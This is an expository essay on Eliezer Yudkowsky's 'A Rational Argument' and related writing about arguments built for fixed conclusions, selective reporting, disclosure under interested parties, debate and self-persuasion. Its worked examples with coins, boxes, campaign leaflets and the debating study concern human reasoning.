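# Yudkowsky's "A Rational Argument": why arguments built for fixed conclusions fail

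## What the post claims, and how it builds on "The Bottom Line"

*A Rational Argument* (2007) is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He argues that nobody can build a rational argument for a conclusion chosen in advance, even using only true and relevant facts. In his view, an argument is rational because of how its author reached the conclusion, and the finished text may show no trace of that process.

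The essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his website, that he posted to the blog daily from August 2007 because he guessed a daily deadline would make him write faster. In early 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog and forum about reasoning, and moved his old posts there as initial content. According to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the posts formed "sequences", collections to be read in a set order, and later became a book. Readers usually call the whole collection the Sequences.

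The essay is one of several posts on the same theme. The index at GreaterWrong (2007), an alternative viewer for LessWrong, lists "The Bottom Line" on 28 September, "What Evidence Filtered Evidence?" on 29 September, "Rationalization" on 30 September, a reading list on 1 October and "A Rational Argument" on 2 October. The others depend on the idea presented in "The Bottom Line".

### Two boxes and a sheet of paper

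Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) opens with an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. There are clues to which one, but none is perfectly reliable. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to carry a blue stamp, and the narrator suspects that no diamond box is ever shiny. A clever arguer approaches both owners and offers to argue that the diamond is in the box of whoever bids more. The owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond. The arguer then fills in the space above with the evidence that B has a blue stamp, A is shiny, and B is lighter than A, and leaves out every sign that favours A.

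The "bottom line" here is the conclusion of an argument, and the question to ask is whether the author wrote it before or after the lines above it. A clever arguer is someone paid or otherwise motivated to defend a fixed conclusion, who says only true things but leaves out the evidence against it.

Yudkowsky judges how much the arguer's conclusion is worth as evidence by its entanglement with the diamond's location. Entanglement is his word for a correlation, produced by cause and effect, between a statement or belief and the fact it is about. A thermometer reading is entangled with the temperature because the temperature moves the mercury. For the arguer's conclusion, he asks the reader to picture many possible worlds, some with the diamond in box A and some with it in box B, and to consider only those in which the arguer has written "box B". The diamond really is in B in some definite fraction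 of these worlds. The bidding determines that fraction, because it made the arguer write B rather than A. After that, only a change to the written conclusion or to the contents of the boxes could alter the fraction. Adding forty supporting signs higher up the page changes neither, so the fraction stays the same as when the rest of the page was blank.

A likelihood ratio makes the point more exact. It is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the owners cannot read the signs and bid without knowing what their boxes hold. Then the arguer is just as likely to write "box B" when the diamond is in A as when it is in B. The ratio is 1, so the written conclusion gives a listener who began at 50% no reason to change that estimate. Yudkowsky allows that the ratio might differ from 1 in practice. Owners with a good case might be more willing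 to hire an advertiser, or owners who fear that their box is empty might bid higher, but in either case the information comes from the bids.

He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who first writes down all the distinguishing signs of both boxes, then weighs them, and ends the page with an estimate of 85% that the diamond is in B. The boxes affect the signs, and the signs affect what the inquirer writes, so different signs would have led to a different number. If the inquirer weighs signs well, the diamond will be in B in about 85 of every 100 cases where the page ends with that figure. For a listener who started at even odds, that is a likelihood ratio of 0.85 to 0.15, or a little under 6. The arguer may write almost the same words, but only the inquirer's conclusion is good evidence about the diamond.

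The blue stamp still has some value as evidence. Yudkowsky's claim is about the conclusion written on the bottom line, and he waited until the next day's post to ask how a listener should treat true signs selected by an interested party.

"The Bottom Line" is mainly about the reader's own thinking. Yudkowsky's example is a car that squeals when it brakes. The driver does not want to pay for new brakes and looks for reasons why the car might not need them. The driver has already decided by the rule "never repair anything expensive", and the driver's chances of survival depend on whether that is a good rule. However ingenious the reasons that come afterwards, they do not change how the brakes perform. Yudkowsky concludes that a person's effectiveness as a rationalist depends on "whichever algorithm actually writes the bottom line".

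The story idealises the arguer, who writes the conclusion in ink that cannot be erased. A commenter, austhinker, noted that people often only pencil in their conclusions. For example, someone might start at 65 where an unbiased reasoner would say 45, collect arguments in a biased way, and end at 55, which is still wrong but less so. Austhinker thought that repeated corrections over many years can remove nearly all of the original bias, and often do in science and philosophy. This seems to describe people accurately. It also limits the claim, because later arguments are useless only to the extent that the arguer was never going to revise the conclusion.

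Two days later, Yudkowsky's *Rationalization* (2007) named the two procedures. Rationality runs forward from evidence to a conclusion the reasoner does not yet know, while rationalisation starts with a conclusion already fixed on other grounds and works backward to find arguments for it. Yudkowsky disliked the word "rationalisation" because it suggests making something rational, and he compared it to calling lying "truthization". Arguing for a fixed proposition can win it more believers but cannot make it truer. Beliefs become more accurate only when they change, and rationalisation keeps them from changing.

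### The Snodgrass campaign

"A Rational Argument" puts the reader in the role of the advocate. You are a campaign manager reading a book on rationality, and Mortimer Q. Snodgrass has just hired you for his run as Green candidate for Mayor of Hadleyburg. You want to know how to construct an impeccable rational argument that Snodgrass is the best candidate. Yudkowsky replies that you can't, because you specified the conclusion first. He says this holds even if every fact you cite is true as far as you know and is relevant evidence under Bayes's rule, the theorem that governs how far evidence should shift a probability.

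A story about a questionnaire shows why. The town newspaper, the Hadleyburg Trumpet, sent 16 questions to every candidate, but a meteorite destroyed its offices before it could publish the answers. Snodgrass compares well with his opponents on every question except Question 11, which asks whether the candidate is, or has ever been, a supervillain. The manager is tempted to leave out Question 11 and publish the rest as campaign literature.

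Yudkowsky thinks this crosses the line into rationalisation. He explains that voters who receive 15 flattering answers cannot reason from the answers alone. They must also consider that a campaign chose to present those answers, and infer that there is something they have not seen.

He then argues that the manager had crossed the line even earlier, by asking whether the questionnaire was favourable to Snodgrass before deciding whether to publish it. If Snodgrass had done well on all 16 questions and the manager had printed every one, nothing would be missing from the page, but voters would have received nothing if the results had been bad. Someone still trying to choose a candidate would have no motive to hold back useful information.

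This stricter claim holds better for the manager than for the voters. A voter who reads all 16 answers, and knows that there were 16, is missing nothing from that document, whatever the campaign's motive for printing it. If the voter is missing anything, it is in other documents that the campaign has withheld.

The essay then gives an example of bad reasoning from true premises to a true conclusion: all rectangles are quadrilaterals; all squares are quadrilaterals; therefore all squares are rectangles. Replacing "squares" with "rhombuses" keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. Yudkowsky refuses to excuse such an argument even when its conclusion is true, because the flaw may affect how people revise their beliefs when new evidence comes in, and because sloppiness is habit-forming. His larger complaint is that the syllogism leaves out the real reason squares are rectangles,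 which is that they have four right angles. He calls this a "hypocritical syllogism", one whose stated reasons are disconnected from its real reasons.

The Snodgrass leaflet has the same defect. It offers 15 answers as the reason to support him, but the manager supports him because he is the client. The two cases differ in that anyone can check the syllogism and see that it fails, whereas each of the 15 answers may count in Snodgrass's favour.

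A commenter, blobusus, asked whether two people could produce the same argument and one of them be incorrect because he wrote it backward. Yudkowsky compared the backward arguer to someone who buys a lottery ticket that happens to win. Winning doesn't make the purchase rational. An argument written backward may match the truth by luck, but its author would have reached the same conclusion had the truth been otherwise. Yudkowsky uses "rational" to describe a method, and critics who apply the word to the text of an argument disagree with him here.

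For a manager who does want to offer an honest argument, Yudkowsky says there is only one way to go about it:

1. Collect all the evidence you can about the candidates while you are still working for none of them.
2. Draw up the checklist by which you yourself will decide who is best.
3. Work through it.
4. Approach the candidate who comes out on top.
5. Offer to run that candidate's campaign.
6. When the campaign needs literature, print the checklist.

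The principle behind the steps is that whatever actually decided the bottom line is the only thing an author can honestly write above it.

"The Bottom Line" warns about private thought, and "A Rational Argument" extends the warning to what people may tell others. The earlier essay's story of the boxes left open the possibility that a more scrupulous arguer could do better. The campaign manager in "A Rational Argument" tries to use facts that are both true and relevant, but fails for the same reason, which is that the conclusion was fixed in advance. The essay also holds that honesty requires much more than not lying. A manager could publish accurate facts, even a complete set of them, and still fall short by presenting as reasons things that played no part in the decision.

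### How well the six steps hold up

Readers began testing the procedure as soon as the post appeared, but the text they read differed slightly from today's. LessWrong marks almost all the older comments, including some from around 2014, as responses to a previous version, while a comment from around 2019 has no such mark. Early objections may therefore not fit every phrase of the current text, which is nearly identical to the version at Read the Sequences, an online copy of the book. Later posts have continued to link to *A Rational Argument*, and GreaterWrong's copy lists them, including a notice for a reading group in May 2026.

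One weakness is that a voter cannot tell an honest checklist from a tailored one. Hanson had raised the general problem in a comment on *The Bottom Line*, asking what would count as evidence that an author wrote the conclusion last and observing that newspapers and academic journals do little to provide any. Austhinker proposed three tests: a record of accuracy, no incentive for bias, and spot checks of whether the author sampled the evidence fairly. The honest manager fails the incentive test because Snodgrass is paying the manager's wages by the time the voter reads the checklist. A dishonest manager can tailor the questions as easily as the answers, by choosing 16 criteria on which Snodgrass leads and printing all the results.

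This problem would remain even if every manager were honest. Suppose that a hundred would-be managers follow the six steps, and 60 favour a rival while 40 favour Snodgrass. Snodgrass hires one of the 40 and prints that manager's checklist. Every line on it is sincere, but the checklist is still filtered evidence, meaning evidence that reaches a listener because someone selected it for the side it supports. Here the candidate did the selecting instead of the manager. The six steps can help a manager reason soundly, but they help the voter who reads the leaflet much less.

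The procedure also has no step for evidence that arrives after the manager is hired, as it does in Yudkowsky's story. A manager who joined Snodgrass on the strength of an honest checklist, and then read his answer to Question 11, could no longer print the old list as a true account of why Snodgrass is the best candidate. The principle about what decides the bottom line suggests adding the new item, working through the list again, and resigning if a rival now comes out ahead. But a manager who is unwilling to resign has had a fixed conclusion since the first day of the job.

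The commenter mtraven objected that the scheme had "approximately zero relationship" to how real campaigns work. Campaign managers, mtraven wrote, belong to ideologically biased social networks, and their job is to strengthen the ties between voters and a candidate by whatever means necessary, mostly propaganda. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which sets out what an honest case would require and doesn't claim that campaigns meet that standard. Mtraven's stronger objection was that many electoral choices depend on values, as with abortion, and that reasoning can identify the candidate who shares a voter's moral view but can't supply the view. Another commenter, pnrjulius, answered that facts bear on such questions too, such as whether fetuses feel pain and what social effects a ban would have. But a checklist needs weights as well as facts. Two honest managers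 with the same evidence and different values could end up working for different candidates, and a voter would need to know the weights before either list was of much use.

James_Bach, also commenting on the essay, called the checklist "doomed". He argued that people weigh evidence through murky impressions and through beliefs that mostly did not come from reasoning. His objection applies to the second step, which depends on managers knowing what decides their choice. A manager who warmed to Snodgrass's manner might sincerely list Snodgrass's policies instead, and so produce a hypocritical syllogism without lying. The LessWrong wiki's entry on rationalisation includes both conscious and unconscious forms, but the six steps guard only against the conscious form.

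Raw_Power suggested a different remedy, giving the survey to a body that works for none of the candidates and is funded by the voters. Such a body would have an interest in showing all the evidence. When asked for examples, pnrjulius named Politico, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org. This deals with the incentive more directly than the six steps do, because the people who compile the list never go to work for the winner. Yudkowsky's own advice made the audience responsible for checking. When a commenter called Flynn asked whether anyone could ever construct an unbiased argument on another person's behalf, he replied that valid evidence stays valid whatever the motives of the person who cites it, but that listeners would be wise to add it up themselves and check with one or more sides for omitted arguments.

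## What a listener should infer from a one-sided case

The blue stamp on box B is equally good evidence of a diamond whether or not the person pointing it out is paid to argue. On this view, a listener should judge an argument by its premises and logic and ignore the arguer's motives.

James_Bach, the commenter who called the checklist doomed, defended this view in reply to Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that attacking a self-consistent account solely because its author was looking for evidence in its favour is equivalent to an ad hominem fallacy, the mistake of answering the person instead of the argument. He distrusted working backward from a conclusion, which he thought generally self-deceptive, but he could not disqualify an argument on that ground alone. He thought anyone who wants to defeat it should offer counter-evidence, or reasoning that fits more reliable facts.

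Hanson replied that many commenters seemed to believe in an axiom of reasoning that an argument's persuasiveness doesn't depend on the process that produced it. "There is no such axiom, nor should there be," he wrote. Yudkowsky added that, depending on the process, a listener may have to infer that there is evidence nobody has shown them.

Yudkowsky's listener avoids the ad hominem fallacy of rejecting facts because of who cites them. The listener keeps every fact and asks what other evidence exists. The speaker's motives are relevant because they affect what the speaker would have left out. Bach's point still holds wherever no omitted evidence could change the answer.

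### Reporting rules

Yudkowsky had set out the problem a few days earlier in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), where the listener cannot inspect the boxes and has only the clever arguer's word. Each statement is valid evidence, so a Bayesian, who revises probabilities by Bayes's rule, seems bound to update on it. But an arguer with enough signs to choose from could then make the listener believe anything.

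His solution separates a fact from the report of it. The listener has learned that a speaker chose to state this fact, following some rule for deciding which facts to pass on. The listener may know this reporting rule or have to guess it. Given the rule, the listener should ask how probable the report was under each hypothesis.

Yudkowsky's example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, worked out two cases in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (2019).

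In the first case, the speaker always reports flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show. The listener can treat the three heads like flips seen in person. Each head is twice as probable from a coin that favours heads, so the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8:1, a probability of about 0.89. In the second case, the speaker reports every head and nothing else. The listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, and each of those halves the odds. The odds are then 1:16, a probability of about 0.06.

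Most advocates fall somewhere between these two. Suppose a speaker wants a listener to believe that a coin favours heads, and has time to mention only three of ten flips. Whenever the ten flips include at least three heads, the speaker reports three of those heads, chosen at random. A coin that favours heads yields at least three heads in about 99.7% of runs of ten flips, and a coin that favours tails does so in about 70%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, so the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.59. The listener learns little from the report because the speaker could usually have made it with either coin.

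The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the best choice depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch to door 3, which hides the money two times in three. If the host opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, the contestant should stay with door 1.

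### The missing supervillain answer

The same method can be applied to the Snodgrass leaflet without Question 11, using illustrative numbers. Suppose voters know the questionnaire asked about supervillains, and before reading the leaflet they think there is a 1% chance that Snodgrass is a supervillain. Suppose also that his campaign would always omit the answer if he were one, and would omit it 5% of the time if he weren't, perhaps to save space or because the question seemed silly.

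The omission is then 20 times more probable if Snodgrass is guilty than if he is innocent. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:99 by 20 gives 20:99, or a probability of about 17%. Voters can accept all 15 good answers and still reach this estimate. They should still think him probably innocent, but the risk is 17 times what it was, and they may reasonably decide that the good answers don't make up for it.

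The result depends heavily on the 5%. If innocent campaigns dropped the question half the time, the likelihood ratio would be only 2 and the probability would rise to about 2%. If they never dropped it, the omission would prove guilt. Voters who have never heard of Question 11 can suspect that the campaign has hidden something, but they have little idea what it is or how much it matters.

### When selection matters less

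Mathematics offers a counterexample to distrusting all motivated arguments. In the comments on *Against the Bottom Line*, a LessWrong post by gRR, one reader objected that a proof is no less correct because its author set out to prove the theorem. The reader added that Bayesian reasoning approaches classical logic in the limit, so Yudkowsky's claim might fail for uncertain arguments too.

The objection is right about proofs. A false statement has no valid proof, however hard a motivated person searches for one, and no omitted fact can overturn a valid proof. A listener who can check each step doesn't need to know anything about the author. The second part of the objection doesn't follow, because further evidence can outweigh a blue stamp. As LESS, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, wrote, deductive reasoning can run backward, but omitting evidence from a probabilistic argument breaks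 the link between the final belief and its object.

A commenter replying to gRR's post showed that a one-sided search can still carry information. Suppose Bob wants to convince you of X and looks for a proof. If he finds one, you become certain of X. If you know that he looked and found none, X should seem less likely to you than before. The commenter concluded that Bob can keep you from learning anything, for example by staying silent, but cannot make your beliefs less accurate on balance.

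The same reasoning applies beyond proofs. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) objects that *The Bottom Line* overlooks how hard it is to make a convincing argument. Clever arguers with ordinary resources cannot do it for many false claims, so a convincing argument is usually more probable when the claim is true. Suppose, with invented figures, that an arguer can produce a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%. Failure to produce one has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and lowers that confidence from 50% to 20%.

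This is compatible with Yudkowsky's story of the boxes. The arguer can write "box B" whatever the evidence, but a good case for box B requires signs that favour it, and the arguer may not find enough. But dkl9's point depends on the listener's standards. If an arguer could convince the listener of anything, the ratio would be 1.

A poor case from a capable advocate can therefore count against the advocate's side. In *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma*, a post on the economics website Econlib, the author kept receiving links from a very intelligent defender of a movement, found the defence weak, and came to think even less of the movement. Silence may also hurt an advocate with a weak case. If the defender had stopped writing, the author might have taken this as a sign that the defender had run out of evidence.

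In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky warned against misusing his argument to dismiss any unwelcome case on the ground that somebody filtered it. He called this a fully general counterargument, meaning an objection that can be used against any conclusion and so gives no information about a particular one. He reasoned that if a contrary argument annoys you, you probably know the dispute and have already heard your own side's strongest points. The argument then gives you no reason to infer that there are further points in your favour, so you have to accept the uncomfortable facts as evidence.

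Yudkowsky thought someone hearing only one side of an unfamiliar dispute should be much more careful. He even suggested that nobody can really trust natural selection without first listening to creationists for five minutes. Creationists have every motive to present the best objections, so a listener who hears only weak ones can infer that strong ones are scarce. His advice to partisans seems less sound. Many people who are angry about an issue know their own side's slogans but have never studied its best evidence. They may be right to suspect there is more to say for their side, but they would have to find it before relying on it.

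### When the listener guesses the wrong rule

According to Davis, selective reporting will never mislead a Bayesian who knows the speaker's rule. This is true on average. In the Snodgrass example, the campaign omits the answer in just under 6% of cases, and voters then estimate a 17% chance of guilt. In the other 94% it prints the answer, and voters learn that he is innocent. These estimates average 1%, the voters' starting estimate, so the campaign cannot predictably shift their beliefs by omitting the answer. Voters can still be wrong in a particular case, such as when Snodgrass is innocent but comes under suspicion because the printer ran out of space.

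A listener who misjudges the rule has no such protection. The coin example gave 0.89 or 0.06 for the same three heads, so a listener who mistakes an advocate for an impartial reporter can be badly wrong. Davis also imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In ten thousand flips it will produce about 100 tails, and a speaker who reports only those can convince a trusting listener that the coin strongly favours tails. False theories likewise have some true facts that support them, and a large enough subject will have many such facts.

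Comparing speakers helps when their biases differ. If only one of them favours heads, her reports will stand out from the others'. Comparison helps much less when all the speakers share the same bias, and Davis built a second model to show how honest people could come to share one. In it, the Green faction controls a city where some facts seem to favour the Greens, some favour the rival Blues, and some are neutral. Residents face social punishment if they report more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones.

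Davis supposes that nine facts bear on a decision, three of each kind, and scores the public discussion by its entropy, a measure of how evenly people mention the facts. Perfectly even coverage scores 3.17. Green partisans who suppress every Blue fact score 2.58. Truth-seekers who stay within the limit score 3.03, because different people choose different Blue facts and all three eventually get mentioned, though less often than the others. Davis told readers to be suspicious of these made-up assumptions, and one commenter doubted that hearing six facts with three hidden leaves a listener as well off as hearing six honest ones. The precise scores mean little, but the model shows how a whole community can filter evidence without anyone intending to deceive.

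His partial remedy is for speakers to reveal how they choose what to report, and he concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". This counts somewhat in the campaign manager's favour, because readers of a leaflet that openly campaigns for Snodgrass can tell which way its author has filtered the facts. The same 15 answers would mislead more people in a voter guide that appeared neutral.

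Listeners often have to work out the facts and the reporting rules together. *The Impossibility of Rationally Analyzing Partisan News* (2023) describes two camps of news sources, each with some reliable and some unreliable members. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. The reader's view of the facts then determines which sources they trust, and that trust supports their view of the facts.

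Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of reasoning, argued that there is a deeper difficulty. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), he claims that no Bayesian listener who hears a series of statements can meet all four of these conditions:

1. The listener has a rich hypothesis space. For any set of statements that a computer program could list one by one, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.
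2. The listener believes that the speaker is honest. If the speaker claims X, the listener gives X a probability of 1.
3. The listener's beliefs are minimally consistent. The probabilities of a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
4. The listener's beliefs are computable, so that an algorithm could work out the probability of any statement.

Demski's proof assumes the first three conditions and shows that the fourth must fail. Because the hypothesis space is rich, the listener gives some probability to the speaker listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If the speaker keeps stating such theorems, this probability will eventually pass 50%. The listener is then more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually state each theorem. Since the listener believes whatever the speaker says, every theorem must already have a probability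 above 50%. By the third condition, every statement that the axioms disprove must have a probability below 50%. An algorithm that computed the listener's beliefs could therefore separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians have shown that no algorithm can do this.

The argument is surprising because the speaker can be simple. The listener may easily predict the next statement but find it impossible to compute what all the later ones imply. Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and says he is unsure that the proof works exactly as he sketched it. The first condition might have to require some probability for one particular order of listing.

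Commenters questioned whether the result concerns filtering at all. One argued that the problem comes from requiring a listener to reason now about everything a speaker will ever say, which would be a problem whether or not the speaker was honest. Demski replied that he had come to the idea through a confusion about filtered evidence, but agreed that, as research, it would be better presented as a negative result about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. He also admitted that the usual Bayesian method still seems compelling in practice and that he had no realistic case where it fails. A voter considering one missing answer can safely use that method, but faces the ordinary difficulty of estimating how often innocent campaigns leave things out.

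### Silence as bad news

Economists had studied similar problems since the early 1980s, usually with a seller in place of the clever arguer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks what buyers should conclude when a seller who cannot lie withholds some of the truth. His example is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers cannot see inside, but they know the seller has counted the apples.

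A seller whose box holds 100 apples will say so, since buyers will then pay the most. Buyers can therefore infer from silence that the box holds 99 or fewer. A seller with 99 apples then gains by saying so, and the same reasoning continues down to an empty box. If the seller says only that there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Rational buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what they hear, so the seller can do no better than to tell them everything. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again.

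Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also noted that the result assumes the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. That assumption is often false outside the model. If some sellers have not counted their apples, a buyer can no longer infer from silence that a box is empty, just as the innocent campaigns that drop Question 11 keep the voters' estimate at 17%.

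Milgrom then considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items that will fit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. The salesman now leaves out the unfavourable data, as a clever arguer would, but the buyer expects this and allows for it.

Yudkowsky advised listeners to check with more than one side. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary for bringing out all the relevant information if the listener reasons strategically, knows which facts are relevant, and knows what each party wants. If the listener lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, although it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. So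 a second advocate is most useful to an inexperienced listener when the two advocates want opposite outcomes.

All these results depend on people drawing the right inference from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Each sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it before the receiver acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least until they had received repeated feedback.

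An election is very different from a simple game, and voters seldom get the feedback that might correct them. If they reason like the receivers in this experiment, many will think better of Snodgrass than the missing answer warrants, and a manager who expects this has good reason to leave the answer out.

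## Whether an arguer may start from the conclusion

In Yudkowsky's six steps, the manager gathers evidence before favouring any candidate. In *Against the Bottom Line*, gRR objected that people can't think in that order. gRR first reaches a conclusion by an intuitive process that is usually closed to introspection, then looks for a chain of reasoning that supports it, and finally checks the chain and changes or discards whatever is faulty. gRR thought that an argument has no direction without a conclusion to aim at.

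gRR placed the danger in the checking. People stop too early when an argument favours the conclusion they want. If they do find a flaw, they look for a better argument for the same conclusion, but they don't make that effort for its rivals.

A commenter replied that none of this contradicts Yudkowsky. If someone tries out a conclusion, explores the arguments on both sides and sometimes rejects it, then "it wasn't really a bottom line", because the person was still deciding. The commenter said the quality of the whole procedure matters, including the exploring and rejecting. gRR accepted the point, taking a bottom line to be a conclusion that its author refuses to change, or the one the author finally acts on. The commenter still thought that writing down even a tentative conclusion too early tempts people to stop looking.

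Another commenter noticed that the curious inquirer also begins with part of her conclusion. She knows her page will end with a probability that box B holds the diamond, and lacks only the number. She could write 50% at the start and revise it after each sign, and the calculation would be the same. On this view, the clever arguer's fault is ignoring the signs that favour box A, and the order of writing matters little.

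gRR complained that such readings depart from what Yudkowsky wrote, and compared them to the liberal readings of the Bible that atheists object to. The complaint has some force. The arguer in the story of the boxes both writes the conclusion first and leaves out evidence, so the story alone can't show which of the two does the harm. The Snodgrass essay separates them. Yudkowsky objects to the manager even when all 16 answers are on the page, and there the fault can only be that the manager would have kept working for Snodgrass whatever the answers were.

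gRR's claim about psychology also seems too broad. One commenter granted that people may have to guess first and justify afterwards when an idea is small enough to think through in a few minutes. But an answer to a question such as why the dinosaurs died out rests on many small steps. People can guess and check each step without having guessed the final answer.

People find it harder to tell whether their own conclusions are open to change than whether someone else's are. A commenter asked gRR how often those intuitive conclusions turned out to be faulty. "Too frequently for comfort," gRR answered, adding that each failure lowered gRR's trust in intuition. Someone who can't remember any such failures has reason to suspect that their conclusions are fixed. In a later rerun thread on *The Bottom Line*, a reader reported seeing LessWrong users argue from fixed conclusions more often than one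 would expect of aspiring rationalists, especially once a discussion became contentious.

Some readers of gRR's post preferred to start from several conclusions. One was deciding whether to change a start-up's product drastically and argued for each option to a cofounder. Months of experience in the field favoured keeping the product, but the reader also argued for changing it because those months were a sunk cost. Another reader chose an option more or less at random and spent hours imagining how to defend it to family and colleagues. It was so hard to defend that the reader switched to the other option. The exercise reminded this reader of a court, although imagining critics also pushed the reader towards whatever would feel least shameful.

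### Setting two biased searches against each other

Yudkowsky described the theory behind most legal systems as a belief that two biased humans are easier to find than one unbiased one. In theory, the prosecution and the defence should together show the court all the evidence, because someone will have a motive to present each piece. He thought two clever arguers would serve almost as well as one curious inquirer in the case of the two boxes. He was much less hopeful about problems with many sides and non-obvious answers, because he thought "Blues and Greens screaming at each other" would not readily find those answers.

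The number of boxes matters because, with only two, any sign against A is a sign for B, and one of the arguers will want to mention it. If there are ten boxes and only the owners of A and B have hired arguers, neither arguer has a reason to mention a blue stamp on box F, even though the diamond may be in it.

Davis (2023), in *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*, explained more fully what problem debate corrects. Once people have reached a conclusion, even too early, searching for more arguments tends to entrench it. In a debate, someone who wants to find counterarguments looks for them, and a listener can then consider both sides' arguments. Davis credited the long success of debates and courts to this division of labour, but he saw three flaws in it.

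Debate mostly benefits onlookers who have not yet taken a side, since debaters rarely change their minds. It can also waste evidence. If the defence finds evidence that would help the prosecution, it has no incentive to report it, and the prosecution may never find it on its own.

Davis's remaining objection is that finding a hypothesis worth debating may take more evidence than confirming or refuting it. Suppose a murderer is one of 1,000 residents of a town, all equally suspect at first. Raising the odds of one resident's guilt from 1:999 to even takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999. Going from even odds to a 99% probability takes a further ratio of only 99. If the trial begins once police have a suspect at even odds, most of the evidence needed to reach 99% was gathered before either lawyer was involved.

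A debate can still serve its audience well if listeners allow for each speaker's one-sidedness. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, the philosopher Bernhard Salow describes a juror who has just heard a fairly compelling prosecution. The juror should keep an open mind, because the incriminating facts were no more compelling than one would expect from one-sided advocacy. If the defence then turns out weaker than expected, the juror should conclude that the defendant is probably guilty.

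Salow applies the same reasoning to people searching on their own behalf. Suppose someone wants to doubt evolution and chooses a creationist book over a biology textbook. If they expect the book to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, they should already have allowed for them. Only facts more awkward than expected should lower their confidence in evolution, and they can't think it especially likely that the book will contain those. Salow concludes that nobody can knowingly set up an inquiry that will probably produce evidence for a favoured answer.

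Salow's conclusion is about evidence, and he allows that people can still manipulate their beliefs in other ways, for instance by printing one side's case in a clean font and the other's in Comic Sans. If he is right, an advocate who remembers having looked only for favourable facts could discount them and stay as well calibrated as anyone else. Whether real advocates do this is a question for experiments.

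### What arguing a side does to the arguer

In ordinary life it is hard to tell whether arguing for a view leads people to believe it or whether they argue for it because they already believe it. Competitive debating avoids this problem by assigning sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two held in person and two online. The debaters argued 19 motions on topics such as geoengineering and freedom of movement in the European Union. After learning the motion and their side, they had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research. They completed one survey just before speaking and another after the debate, which lasted about an hour.

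The researchers measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that certain statements were true, each of which would help one side if it were. For the motion on freedom of movement, one statement was that over 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.
- **Confidence in the position.** Debaters gave the probability that their motion's supporters would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. This excluded their own debate, so that confidence in their own skill would not affect the answer.
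- **Attitudes.** Debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

More accurate answers to the first two sets of questions gave debaters a better chance of a cash prize.

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters supporting the motion rated statements that helped it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. The gap in confidence was 5.9 points, and both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers found no clear effect on donations at that stage, but they found a small one after the debate.

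These effects are modest. Averaged over all three measures, they are about 21% of the average effect in the laboratory studies the researchers reviewed. The researchers also used the judges of the online debates as a neutral benchmark and found that both sides had shifted equally, which suggests that the typical debater's factual beliefs moved by less than four points. But the debaters knew that their sides were assigned at random and were no evidence about the merits of the motion. If they had discounted their own search as Salow's juror discounts the prosecution, there should have been no gap between the two sides.

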